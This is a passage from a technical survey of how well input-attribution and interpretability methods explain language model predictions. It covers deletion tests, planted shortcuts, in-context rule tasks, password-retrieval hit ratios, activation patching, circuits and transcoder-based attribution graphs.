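The theorem covers only continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a similar proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but they don't give one. An embedding consists of continuous numbers, so the theorem applies to a language model if each of these numbers counts as a feature. It would then be about how the output responds to a slight shift of the embedding, and such a shift rarely turns one word into another.

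If absent tokens are masked, Shapley values for the Dallas sentence depend only on the model's outputs for texts that have either "Dallas" or the mask in that position. Two models that agree on all of these texts get the same scores, whatever they would output for "Oakland". The path used by integrated gradients normally misses "Oakland" too. To conclude anything about "Oakland" from the scores, we also need to know something about how the model's outputs for different cities are related.

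Trained language models surely have such regularities. A model that has learned US state capitals from a large amount of text probably handles Oakland much as it handles Dallas. But the theorem covers all functions that a class of networks could represent, including many that no training run would produce, and it doesn't show how common the misleading functions are among trained language models.

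*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out how much such background knowledge matters. It starts with the set of functions that the model might be, given what someone already knows. Learning the model's output for one input removes some functions from the set, and an explanation of that output removes more. The paper calls the explanation informative only if it makes the remaining set less complex. It measures this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

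By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if we know only that the function is differentiable. The function can have the stated slope at the input and a very different slope an arbitrarily short distance away, so the set of functions with that gradient can still fit noise as well as before. The gradient is informative if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be low. For example, if the slope is 1 at the input and can change by no more than 2 per unit of distance, then the output 0.1 further on must be between 0.09 and 0.11 higher. Similarly, SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

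Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions provide no tangible information about complex black-box models unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple, or that the explanation is valid in a whole region around the input. This is too strong for someone with a narrow question, because a correct gradient is a fact about the model even if it doesn't determine the rest of the function. Their warning is better suited to an auditor, who has to infer a model's general behaviour from explanations of a few decisions. They work with tabular data, and their results don't show whether a given language model is simple enough.

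### The current slope and the total effect

Completeness also conflicts with a requirement that many people would consider obvious. A network built from ReLUs divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region it is a linear function:

f(x) = w · x + b

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove that no method with one score per feature can be both complete and weakly dependent on the input for all piecewise-linear functions. Such a function has the form w·x + b within each region, where x is the input. A method is weakly dependent on the input if its scores within a region depend only on w and b, and not on where in the region the input lies. The gradient has this property. Their definition of completeness is broader than usual, and requires only some formula for calculating the output from the scores and the input,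 or the change in output from the scores at the input and at the baseline.

The proof works by counting. With D features, a region has D weights and one constant, but the method produces only D scores, so different functions must share the same scores. With one feature, for example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 3 have the same gradient, so no formula could recover the output from the gradient and x. The proof assumes that a score doesn't encode two numbers, say by interleaving their digits, but no practical method does that. The conflict disappears if the network has no constants, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

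Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give these scores:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the second region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. The scores nevertheless rank x₂ first in one case, x₁ first in another, and tie in the third. Srinivas and Fleuret regard this as counter-intuitive. However, a small network can reproduce their function in both regions by adding two separate parts:

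[x₁ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1)] + [3x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1)]

At x₁ = 4, the first part is 4 + 6 = 10, and at x₂ = 4, the second part is 12 − 6 = 6. These values equal the integrated gradients scores, so the scores correctly measure how much each input has contributed relative to the baseline. The slopes of 3 and 1 correctly measure the effect of a further increase, but a single number per input cannot express both the contribution and this effect.

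Their solution is to give scores to the network's biases as well, the constants that units add to their inputs. For a ReLU network, the output is exactly

f(x) = x · ∂f/∂x + b · ∂f/∂b

where b now stands for all the biases together. They call these terms the full gradient. In the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), both constants are biases equal to 1. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so x and the inner bias get 0, and the outer bias gets the whole output of 1. At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0.5, −1 and 1, which add up to the output of 0.5. The full gradient needs no baseline and has both of the properties that conflict in ordinary scores.

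It does this by scoring the network's biases as well as the input, so it is no longer just a list of input scores. A large network has many biases, and smooth functions such as softmax add more terms, because Srinivas and Fleuret treat whatever the slope leaves unexplained as an extra bias. For images, they merge all the terms into one heat map called FullGrad. FullGrad did better than the methods they compared it with in two pixel-removal tests, but they acknowledge that merging the terms brings back the original conflict.

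The additional terms also depend on how the network is built. For example, x − ReLU(x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) are equal for every x, but at x = 2 the first form credits the whole output of 1 to the bias inside the ReLU, while the second credits it to the bias outside. Ordinary gradients and integrated gradients are the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

### The same function by different steps

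Two networks can compute the larger of two numbers, a and b, by different steps:

a + ReLU(b − a) and b + ReLU(a − b)

For a = 2 and b = 5, the first network starts with 2 and adds a correction of 3, while the second starts with 5 and adds nothing. The two networks have the same output for every input, so any method that satisfies implementation invariance must give them the same scores. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients are 0 for a and 5 for b in both networks, and Shapley values are 1 and 4.

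Layer-wise relevance propagation does not have to be invariant, but here it also gives scores of 0 and 5 for both networks. In the first network, a receives a relevance of 2 directly and −2 through the ReLU, and adding these removes the only sign that the network compared the two numbers. Intervening inside the network does expose the difference, since setting the ReLU's output to zero lowers the first network's answer from 5 to 2 and leaves the second's unchanged.

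A defender of implementation invariance can reply that this difference doesn't matter. Two networks that give the same output for every input will never behave differently, so someone who only wants to predict or check a model's decisions has no reason to care which one is running. This is correct for the two networks above.

For real models, nobody can verify that the outputs are always the same. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens, and any test covers a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a third network ignores a and outputs b. On a test set in which b is always at least as large as a, its outputs match those of the other two. For a = 2 and b = 5, its integrated gradients are again 0 and 5. But it would give the wrong answer for a = 5 and b = 2, and anyone who examined its steps could predict this in advance because it never uses a. The robust rule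 and the shortcut that Barez and colleagues describe may differ in this way.

Shapley values would also have revealed the problem here. They are 0 and 5 for the third network and 1 and 4 for the others, because the calculation includes a run with a = 2 and b = 0, which the test set lacks. Scores that satisfy implementation invariance can therefore distinguish networks that agree on all the tested inputs, but only through differences in their outputs on other inputs. For a text, those other inputs are usually masked or shortened versions of it. Knowing a network's steps could expose a shortcut without anyone having to find an input that triggers it, but only if the account of the steps is correct, and more than one circuit may fit the same behaviour.

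### When retraining reverses the ranking

A model's scores can be accurate and still depend on chance events in its training. In a table of medical data, the perimeter and area of a cell carry almost the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on perimeter and the next a model that relies mostly on area. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examine what this means for rankings of features by importance. They want a ranking to be faithful (it follows the model's scores), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it orders every pair of features). Completeness in this sense does not require the scores to add up to a particular total.

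If one model scores perimeter higher and another scores area higher, no ranking can be complete, stable and consistent with each model's scores. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, say perimeter. If the ranking is also stable, it puts perimeter first for the second model too, which contradicts that model's scores. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, but the argument is so short that the important question is how often training produces models that disagree.

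They trained 20 boosted decision tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order of importance in more than a tenth of the models. In a breast cancer dataset, a measure of perimeter and one of area had a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed in nearly half of the comparisons between models. But highly correlated features did not always change order. In a loan dataset, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed.

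Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where features remain indistinguishable. For the pair in the breast cancer data, averages over 25 models still disagreed roughly 30% of the time. They report no disagreement for averages over 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they had no second average to compare. An average over many models also describes what models trained on these data tend to rely on, and the model in use may rely on something different.

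The theorem concerns importance averaged over a whole dataset and compared across training runs, so it gives no reason to doubt the scores for one prediction by one fixed language model. In a related test on text, Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews five times and ranked neighbouring tokens by the attention they received. For 14.5% of the pairs, including "not" and "bad", at least one of the five models gave a different order from the others. They call this preliminary evidence because attention weights lack properties that their framework relies on. If other attribution methods gave similar results, a claim that film-review classifiers in general rely more on "not" than on "bad" would require scores from several trained models, but the same claim about one classifier would not.

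## Testing token scores where the right answer is known

Only experiments can show how well token scores work on trained language models, because theorems about whole classes of networks don't settle the question. These experiments are hard to design because nobody knows in advance which tokens a model relied on. Most researchers delete some of the tokens and see how the output changes. Others build tasks where they know which part of the text has to matter.

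### Deleting and keeping the top tokens

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being favourable. Deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the words lowers this to 0.3, while keeping only that fifth lowers it to 0.8. The fall of 0.6 measures comprehensiveness, or whether the prediction depends on the top words. The fall of 0.1 measures sufficiency, or whether the top words are enough by themselves. If the ranking is faithful, the first fall should be large and the second small. Liu, Modarressi, Jantsch and their colleagues all used tests of this kind to compare methods.

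Language models learn from ordinary prose and rarely see text with missing tokens. If the output changes when tokens are removed, the model may have lost important information, or it may only be reacting to a strange sentence. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often altering a sentence makes it unnatural. They computed how improbable each of 200 sentences from film reviews was under the model, and counted an altered sentence as unnatural if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. They altered the highest-scoring 10% to 50% of the tokens in several ways. They used two versions of the first-generation Gemma with two billion parameters, one for following general instructions and one fine-tuned to classify the reviews. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

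| Treatment of the top tokens | Unnatural to the general model | Unnatural to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting them | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Unknown-word marker | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask marker | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Blocking attention to them | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning on labels makes a model less sensitive to style, so the fine-tuned model's figures can be low even when its altered texts are unnatural. For this model, all the treatments ranked the attribution methods in much the same order. For the general model, the rankings agreed only when another language model had rewritten the text. The ranking of methods in a deletion test can therefore depend on how the researcher deletes tokens.

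Their alternative is to mask the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens and have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps so as to reverse the prediction. If this fails, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. A better attribution method should let the editor succeed with fewer changes. On film-review sentences, with one of the editors, reversing the fine-tuned model's prediction required masking an average of 33.5% of the tokens with the gradient norm, 45.7% with integrated gradients and 44.6% with random scores. The gradient norm had a much smaller advantage on the general model, where it required masking 41.4% of the tokens, compared with 44.8% for random scores. On news articles, no method consistently beat random scores for the general model.

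Integrated gradients used only five steps in this test, which may partly explain the poor result. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor could also reverse a prediction by exploiting a quirk of the classifier. But their rewritten sentences remove most of the unnatural text, and the weak results for the general model remain.

### Scores that keep more of the text

A deletion test that removes the top-scoring fifth of tokens uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes. Zhao and Aletras devised a gentler test for classifiers, which *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapted to models that generate text. To measure sufficiency, the test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise replaces it with zeros, so a token with a score of 0.7 is kept in about seven of ten random copies. To measure comprehensiveness, the test instead uses the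 score as the probability of removal.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method's average score determines how much of the text is kept. On long film reviews, with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 words on average, Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM kept 62, integrated gradients kept 18 and Value Zeroing kept 8. Because random scores left more of the review for the model to read, they achieved a higher sufficiency (0.132) than every established method in the comparison, including integrated gradients (0.089). Only Grad-ELLM did better, with 0.138.

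Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a text's scores to the same power, chosen so that the new scores average a fixed share. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 average 0.41. Their square roots, 0.9 and 0.1, average 0.5 and keep the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results.

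With this control, attribution methods did better than random scores only when the share was above about one half. This is a problem for heat maps, since people usually look at the few most strongly coloured words. Huang and Chan do not know whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or whether the model needs more context to do the task. On one of their two models, random scores had higher comprehensiveness than every attribution method for film-review sentences.

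ReAGent, the attribution method that Zhao and Shan introduced, did poorly too. It replaces randomly selected tokens with plausible alternatives and raises or lowers their scores according to the effect on the prediction. Zhao and Shan had reported that it was more faithful than seven other methods across six models. In Huang and Chan's comparison, it had the lowest average sufficiency of all the methods apart from random scores, on both Llama and Mistral. Huang and Chan used different models, so controlling the amount of text may not fully explain why their results differed. The corrected test still replaces embeddings with zeros, so it still gives the model unnatural inputs.

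### Random weights and planted shortcuts

An older test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), does not use deletion. It replaces the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and checks whether the heat maps change. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change. Some maps, including those from guided backpropagation, hardly changed and mostly traced edges in the picture. Pham and colleagues used the same idea to test input marginalisation on a classifier with a randomised last layer. Such a test can rule a method out, but a method that responds to the weights may still rank the tokens badly.

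In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings and colleagues (2022) created a known right answer for text by adding artificial tokens to the training data as shortcuts that determined the label. They checked that the classifier had learned to follow these tokens, so a faithful method should give them the highest scores. Some popular versions of the methods failed even with the simplest shortcuts, and Bastings and colleagues recommended repeating the test for each new combination of task and model. A planted token is an unusually easy target, though, because the classifier can predict the label from that token alone. A language model given a prompt with several examples may have to compare them to work out the task.

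### One example that settles the rule

The tests in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) require such a comparison. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. One prompt has examples that turn "aa" into "aaaa" and "hh" into "hhhh". The rule could be to add two letters or to double them. If another example turns "vvv" into "vvvvv", the rule is to add two, so "i" becomes "iii". If "vvv" becomes six letters instead, the rule is to double, so "i" becomes "ii".

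Only the example with "vvv" separates the two rules, so a model that answers correctly should have to use it, along with at least one other example for comparison. Ye and colleagues therefore counted how often an attribution method ranked this decisive example first, and how often it ranked it in the top two. Their prompts had 10, 50 or 100 examples, and the decisive one could be anywhere except at the beginning. With 10 examples, random guessing would rank it first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

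Five of their six tasks had two competing rules. The other, associative recall, only required the model to look up a letter in the prompt and repeat the number paired with it. Each task had 360 questions, split equally between the rules in the five tasks that had two. The models were Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each task and excluded wrong answers, so a model's failure to learn the task could not explain a poor result.

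They tested erasure, gradient norm, input times gradient and integrated gradients. For the first three, they explained the model's preference for the correct answer over the one the other rule would give. They added up the token scores within each example, except for erasure, where they blocked the model's attention to the whole example. They also tried attention weights, similarity in spelling to the question, and asking the model which example was most informative.

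Erasure did best overall. Ye and colleagues note that this is partly by design, since removing the decisive example makes the question impossible to settle. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best, and integrated gradients had the lowest accuracy on all six tasks. This matches what Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found with different models and a very different test. No method worked well on the three tasks about verbs and objects, tense and articles, and adjectives and title case. Some methods often failed even on associative recall.

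Ye and colleagues suggest that the path used by integrated gradients is especially unsuitable for prompts. The path from zero vectors to the embedding of "excellent" may pass near words such as "good", which still concern the same judgement. But halfway between zeros and a whole prompt, the examples in the prompt may no longer define the same task, so the slopes there could belong to a different one. Replacing the zeros with padding tokens made the results for Gemma-2-2B worse.

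The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, so success on a small model doesn't guarantee success on a larger one. The largest model tested had only 27 billion parameters. Asking the model directly worked better on larger models, particularly for associative recall, but became less accurate as the number of examples increased. The gradient methods stayed as accurate or improved with more examples, even though the right example is harder to guess in a longer prompt.

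### A rule that no token carries

If the question can't be settled without the decisive example, erasure should find that example every time. To learn why it didn't, Ye and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B answer with the example removed. The table gives the model's accuracy without the example under each rule, and how often erasure found the example in the full prompt.

| Task: rule A or rule B | Correct without the example, if A is the rule | Correct without the example, if B is the rule | Erasure: in top two | Erasure: ranked first |
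|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or letter that differs | 98.0% | 0.5% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Verb is "like", or object is a city | 100.0% | – | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Verb ends in "-ing", or sentence begins with "The" | 98.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Contains an adjective, or is in title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 51.1% |

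In the letter-position task, the model almost always applied rule A when the prompt did not determine which rule was correct. When rule A was correct, removing the decisive example did not change the answer, so the example's erasure score was close to zero. When rule B was correct, removing the example reversed the answer, so erasure could identify the example as decisive.

This explanation roughly fits the results. Half of the questions follow the default rule, and for these erasure can only guess among ten examples. If it always succeeded on the other half, the decisive example would rank first in 50% + 5% = 55% of cases and in the top two in 50% + 10% = 60%. For the three tasks with a strong default, the actual figures were 50% to 56% for first place and 53% to 58% for the top two.

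The explanation doesn't obviously fit the task about adjectives and title case. The default was about as weak there as in the adding task, but erasure ranked the right example first only 51.1% of the time, compared with 92.2% in the adding task. However, the accuracies are averages, so they could be the same whether the model was unsure about every question or confidently applied rule A to some questions and rule B to others. Erasure would produce roughly these results if the model was unsure in the adding task and confident in the other one, but Ye and colleagues' averages are not enough to confirm this.

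The default rule comes from the weights rather than from any token in the prompt, so even accurate token scores cannot show it. An observer who sees a low score for the decisive example could conclude that the model ignored the example, that it would have given the same answer without it, or that the method had failed. Ye and colleagues conclude that a full explanation of the model's reasoning may require looking inside the model as well as at the input.

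Their results also raise doubt about whether the decisive example is always the right answer. Someone without prior assumptions would need that example to identify the rule, but a model already biased toward rule A may make the same prediction without it when A is correct. A score near zero then accurately reports the effect of removing the example. However, erasure doesn't show that the same example would have changed the model's prediction if it had supported rule B.

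### A password in irrelevant text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a task with a simpler right answer. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for the password at the end. The model only had to find the sentence and copy a word from it. They included only prompts that the model answered correctly.

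They then scored the tokens for their influence on the answer "Yin" and rescaled the scores to add up to one. The hit ratio is the share of the total that goes to the instructions at the beginning, the sentence with the password and the question. Ideally it would be close to 100%. With Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and a context of 1,000 tokens, it was 11.5% for the gradient norm, 12.2% for input times gradient and 21.2% for AT2, the method that learns which attention heads to rely on. At 4,000 tokens, these figures fell to 2.3%, 1.7% and 6.6%. Giving every token the same score would give a hit ratio of 7.5% at 1,000 tokens and 1.9% at 4,000.

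Zhang and colleagues tested contexts of 10,000 tokens with Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. All the existing methods put more than 90% of the total score on irrelevant text. In a heat map of AT2's scores for a shorter prompt, much of the score on irrelevant text went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to distinguish tokens that are prominent in the attention pattern from those that cause the output.

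Zhang and colleagues based their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), on an experiment with three contradictory passwords. The model favoured the first. They then added a number, called a bias, to the attention comparisons for the tokens of the second password sentence, before softmax turned the comparisons into weights. As they increased the bias, the probability of the second password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

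ABO gives every input token i its own bias αᵢ, shared by all heads and layers. A bias of 0.7 roughly doubles a token's weight before softmax rescales the weights to add up to one. A program then adjusts all the biases to minimise

−log P(target token) + λ Σ σ(αᵢ)

The first term rewards biases that make the model's answer more probable. The second penalises high biases by summing their values under σ, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tokens that don't help produce the answer therefore end up with low biases. The final biases serve as the scores.

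At 1,000 tokens, ABO's hit ratio on LLaMA-2-7B was 41.8%, about twice that of AT2. At 10,000 tokens, it was about 15% on the other two models, compared with 5.6% and 5.0% for AT2, so even ABO put roughly 85% of the total score on the wrong tokens. ABO also requires a separate optimisation for each explanation, and Zhang and colleagues report that the results vary between runs.

A high bias indicates that paying more attention to a token would support the answer, which doesn't quite mean that the token produced it. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the difference with 50 arithmetic problems that models had answered wrongly after overlooking a word. In one, 25% of the remaining dance students took jazz, but the model calculated 25% of all the students. Adding a bias to a hand-picked word, here "remaining", corrected 45 of the 50 answers. The word had too little influence until the bias was added.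 This difference hardly matters for a password that appears only once, but it could for a text that contains the same fact several times.

### What the hit ratio measures

A method can rank every token correctly and still have a low hit ratio. In the Mistral prompts with 10,000 tokens, about 72 tokens were relevant and 9,928 were not. Suppose each relevant token has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 1. Anyone reading off the top 72 would find exactly the right ones, but the hit ratio would be only

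72 × 8 / (72 × 8 + 9,928) = 5.5%

The table lists hit ratios on Mistral-7B alongside the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one. The second figure is calculated from the hit ratio and the number of relevant tokens. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, and AtMan manipulates the model's attention. AT2's hit ratio was 5.6%. For a hit ratio of 50%, relevant tokens would need to score 138 times as high as irrelevant ones on average.

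| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
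| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

By this measure, every attribution method separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer text. Hit ratios still fell steeply, mostly because the longer text has more irrelevant tokens. On LLaMA-2-7B, however, the gradient methods did get worse. Between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, the same quotient fell from 1.6 to 1.2 for the gradient norm and from 1.7 to 0.9 for input times gradient. At 4,000 tokens, input times gradient therefore scored irrelevant tokens higher on average than relevant ones.

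An average could still hide a poor ranking, for instance if one relevant token had a huge score and the rest had almost none. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking more directly, by deleting the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering texts and measuring how often the model was still right. With half of the tokens deleted, the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was 79.6% with the gradient norm, 81.2% with AT2 and 81.7% with ABO, against 45.5% with equal scores. The methods were therefore good at finding text that the model could do without. When only 5% of the tokens remained, accuracy was 10.1% with the gradient norm, 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with ABO. Texts cut this short are also unnatural.

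It is also debatable whether irrelevant text should score zero. Attention weights add up to one, so each additional token takes a little weight from the password, and a small non-zero score may be correct. Even so, ten thousand small scores make a heat map hard to read if the colours are faint and spread over many pages. The hit ratio is a good measure of a passage's share of the total influence, but it makes the methods look much worse than they are at finding the passage.

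### Training a model on missing words

A model can be trained to handle missing tokens, which avoids the need to find a harmless way to delete them from a finished model's input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by fine-tuning models on both complete and masked texts, using models whose original training already included a mask token. Masking every word tests whether the training worked. With no evidence left in the text, the model should choose the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this, which indicates that the masks misled them, while models with masked fine-tuning did about as well as expected. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on normal texts, but it took up to about twice as much training and was unreliable on two of the tasks.

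*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 report by the company Guide Labs on its own model, extends the idea to all of training. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens. Training masks a random share of the tokens in every block of text, from none to all of them, so the mask marker comes to mean that information is missing at a position. A model trained only to predict the next token has no such marker, and zero vectors or padding tokens used in its place are unfamiliar inputs.

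Guide Labs counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the change is of a kind that the model encountered in training. Masked training is meant to ensure the second condition, so that a token's score reflects the effect of removing it and not the effect of giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

The loss in performance seems modest. After training on about 1.35 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs also reports that its four measures of interpretability improved as models grew. These measures assess the recognisable concepts that the company built into the model, for example whether it detects the right ones, so they don't show whether the token scores are accurate.

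The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. Guide Labs defines a token's score as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the token, but it computes the score using integrated gradients, with the mask's embedding as the baseline. Steerling-8B was trained on masks and words, but not on the blends of the two that make up the path between them. Replacing the token outright would fit the guarantee better.

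Even with valid masks, one score per token cannot always predict the effect of masking several. For example, leave-one-out gives "great" and "superb" scores of zero, which do not predict the effect of masking both. Masked training also would not help with Ye and colleagues' prompts, because a model could detect that the decisive example was missing and still fall back on its default rule.

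## Explaining a prediction by the steps inside the model

The word "Texas" never appears in the sentence about Dallas, so no input token can receive a score for it. Token scores also could not show the default rule that Ye and colleagues' models used. To find such steps, researchers keep the text fixed, change a value inside the network, and measure the effect on the output.

### Swapping one activation

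Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect and ideally have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. For the Dallas sentence, the second prompt could be the same sentence with "Oakland", which the model should continue with "Sacramento". The quantity to explain is a difference between two logits, as in contrastive scores:

D = logit("Austin") − logit("Sacramento")

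The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations from the Dallas run. Suppose D is 6 for Dallas and −4 for Oakland. The researcher then runs the Oakland prompt again but overwrites one activation, for example the output of the tenth layer at the city's position, with its stored value from the Dallas run. The later layers work with the altered value. If D is now 1, the effect of the patch is

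effect = (D_patched − D_Oakland) / (D_Dallas − D_Oakland) = (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5

Swapping in this one activation moves the model halfway from "Sacramento" to "Austin". An effect of 0 would mean that the swap made no difference to the choice, and an effect of 1 would mean that it fully restored the Dallas result. Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the network holds the information that separates the two prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers store and replace activations in this way.

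Patching resembles the removal methods for tokens, but the replacement value comes from a real text, so it is closer to the network's usual activations than a zero vector is. The result also depends on the second prompt. A component that responds to the word "capital" has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect, even if the prediction depends on it heavily. One could find that component by pairing the Dallas sentence with a prompt about the largest city in the state.

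Researchers can also patch in the other direction and put an Oakland activation into the Dallas run. This tests whether the original activation is necessary for the model's answer, while the first direction tests whether it is enough to produce that answer. The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads carry the same information, replacing one may change nothing, just as deleting "great" changes nothing while "superb" is still there.

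### From activations to circuits

A large effect at one component does not show which later components use its output. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the possible routes with a tiny transformer that has two layers, one attention head in each, and no feed-forward blocks. If each head simply multiplies what it reads by a matrix, A₁ or A₂, the prediction is a sum over four paths:

logits = xW + xA₁W + xA₂W + xA₁A₂W

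Here x is the embedding and W is the final matrix. The first term is the path that skips both heads, the next two are the paths through one head each, and the last is the path through both. Patching the output of the first head changes the second and fourth terms together. Path patching separates them by giving the altered value only to the second head and the original to the rest of the network. If D still changes, the path through both heads contributes to it.

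A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes the best-known early example, which GPT-2 Small uses to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit consists mainly of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John" so that they copy "Mary".

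A heat map for this sentence might highlight "Mary" and the second "John", but it would not show that the second "John" matters because it repeats the first. The circuit also contains heads that lower the logit of the correct name, and a method that adds all the paths into one score hides this opposing effect.

### Extracting inner features

A circuit of attention heads is still a coarse description, because one head or feed-forward block does many unrelated things in different texts. Single units are often no easier to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction spread over several units. For example, two units can represent three concepts if the three directions point 120 degrees apart. Each unit then responds to more than one concept, but the two units together still indicate which concept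 is present, as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that try to recover these directions. For an activation h, a sparse autoencoder computes a much longer list of numbers f and then tries to rebuild h from it:

f = ReLU(Eh + b) and ĥ = Df

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises activity in f, so most of its numbers are zero for any given token. The columns of D have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D. Each number in f is the strength of one inner feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

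An autoencoder describes an activation but not how the network computed it. Transcoders have the same design and a different target. They read the input of a feed-forward block and learn to produce the block's output, so their features can stand in for the block. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the running sum at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

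ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here ŷₗ is the approximation of the feed-forward output in layer l, a₁ to aₗ are the feature activations in the layers up to l, and each matrix D maps one layer's features into that output. This can shorten the explanation because a single cross-layer feature can replace the chain of near-identical features that a per-layer transcoder needs to carry one concept through several layers. For one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders.

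Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token. They tested the substitution more directly on a smaller model with 18 layers. When they replaced all its feed-forward blocks with 10 million features, it produced the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and the easiest ones, which it answered with more than 80% confidence.

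### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes one prediction, so the substitute model can be corrected to match the original exactly on that prompt. Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each feed-forward output and the transcoder's approximation of it. They add these differences to the substitute as error terms and hold the attention weights and normalisation constants at their recorded values, as DecompX does. The substitute then produces the same logits as the original.

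The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the input tokens, the active inner features, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. An edge from node s to node t has the weight

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

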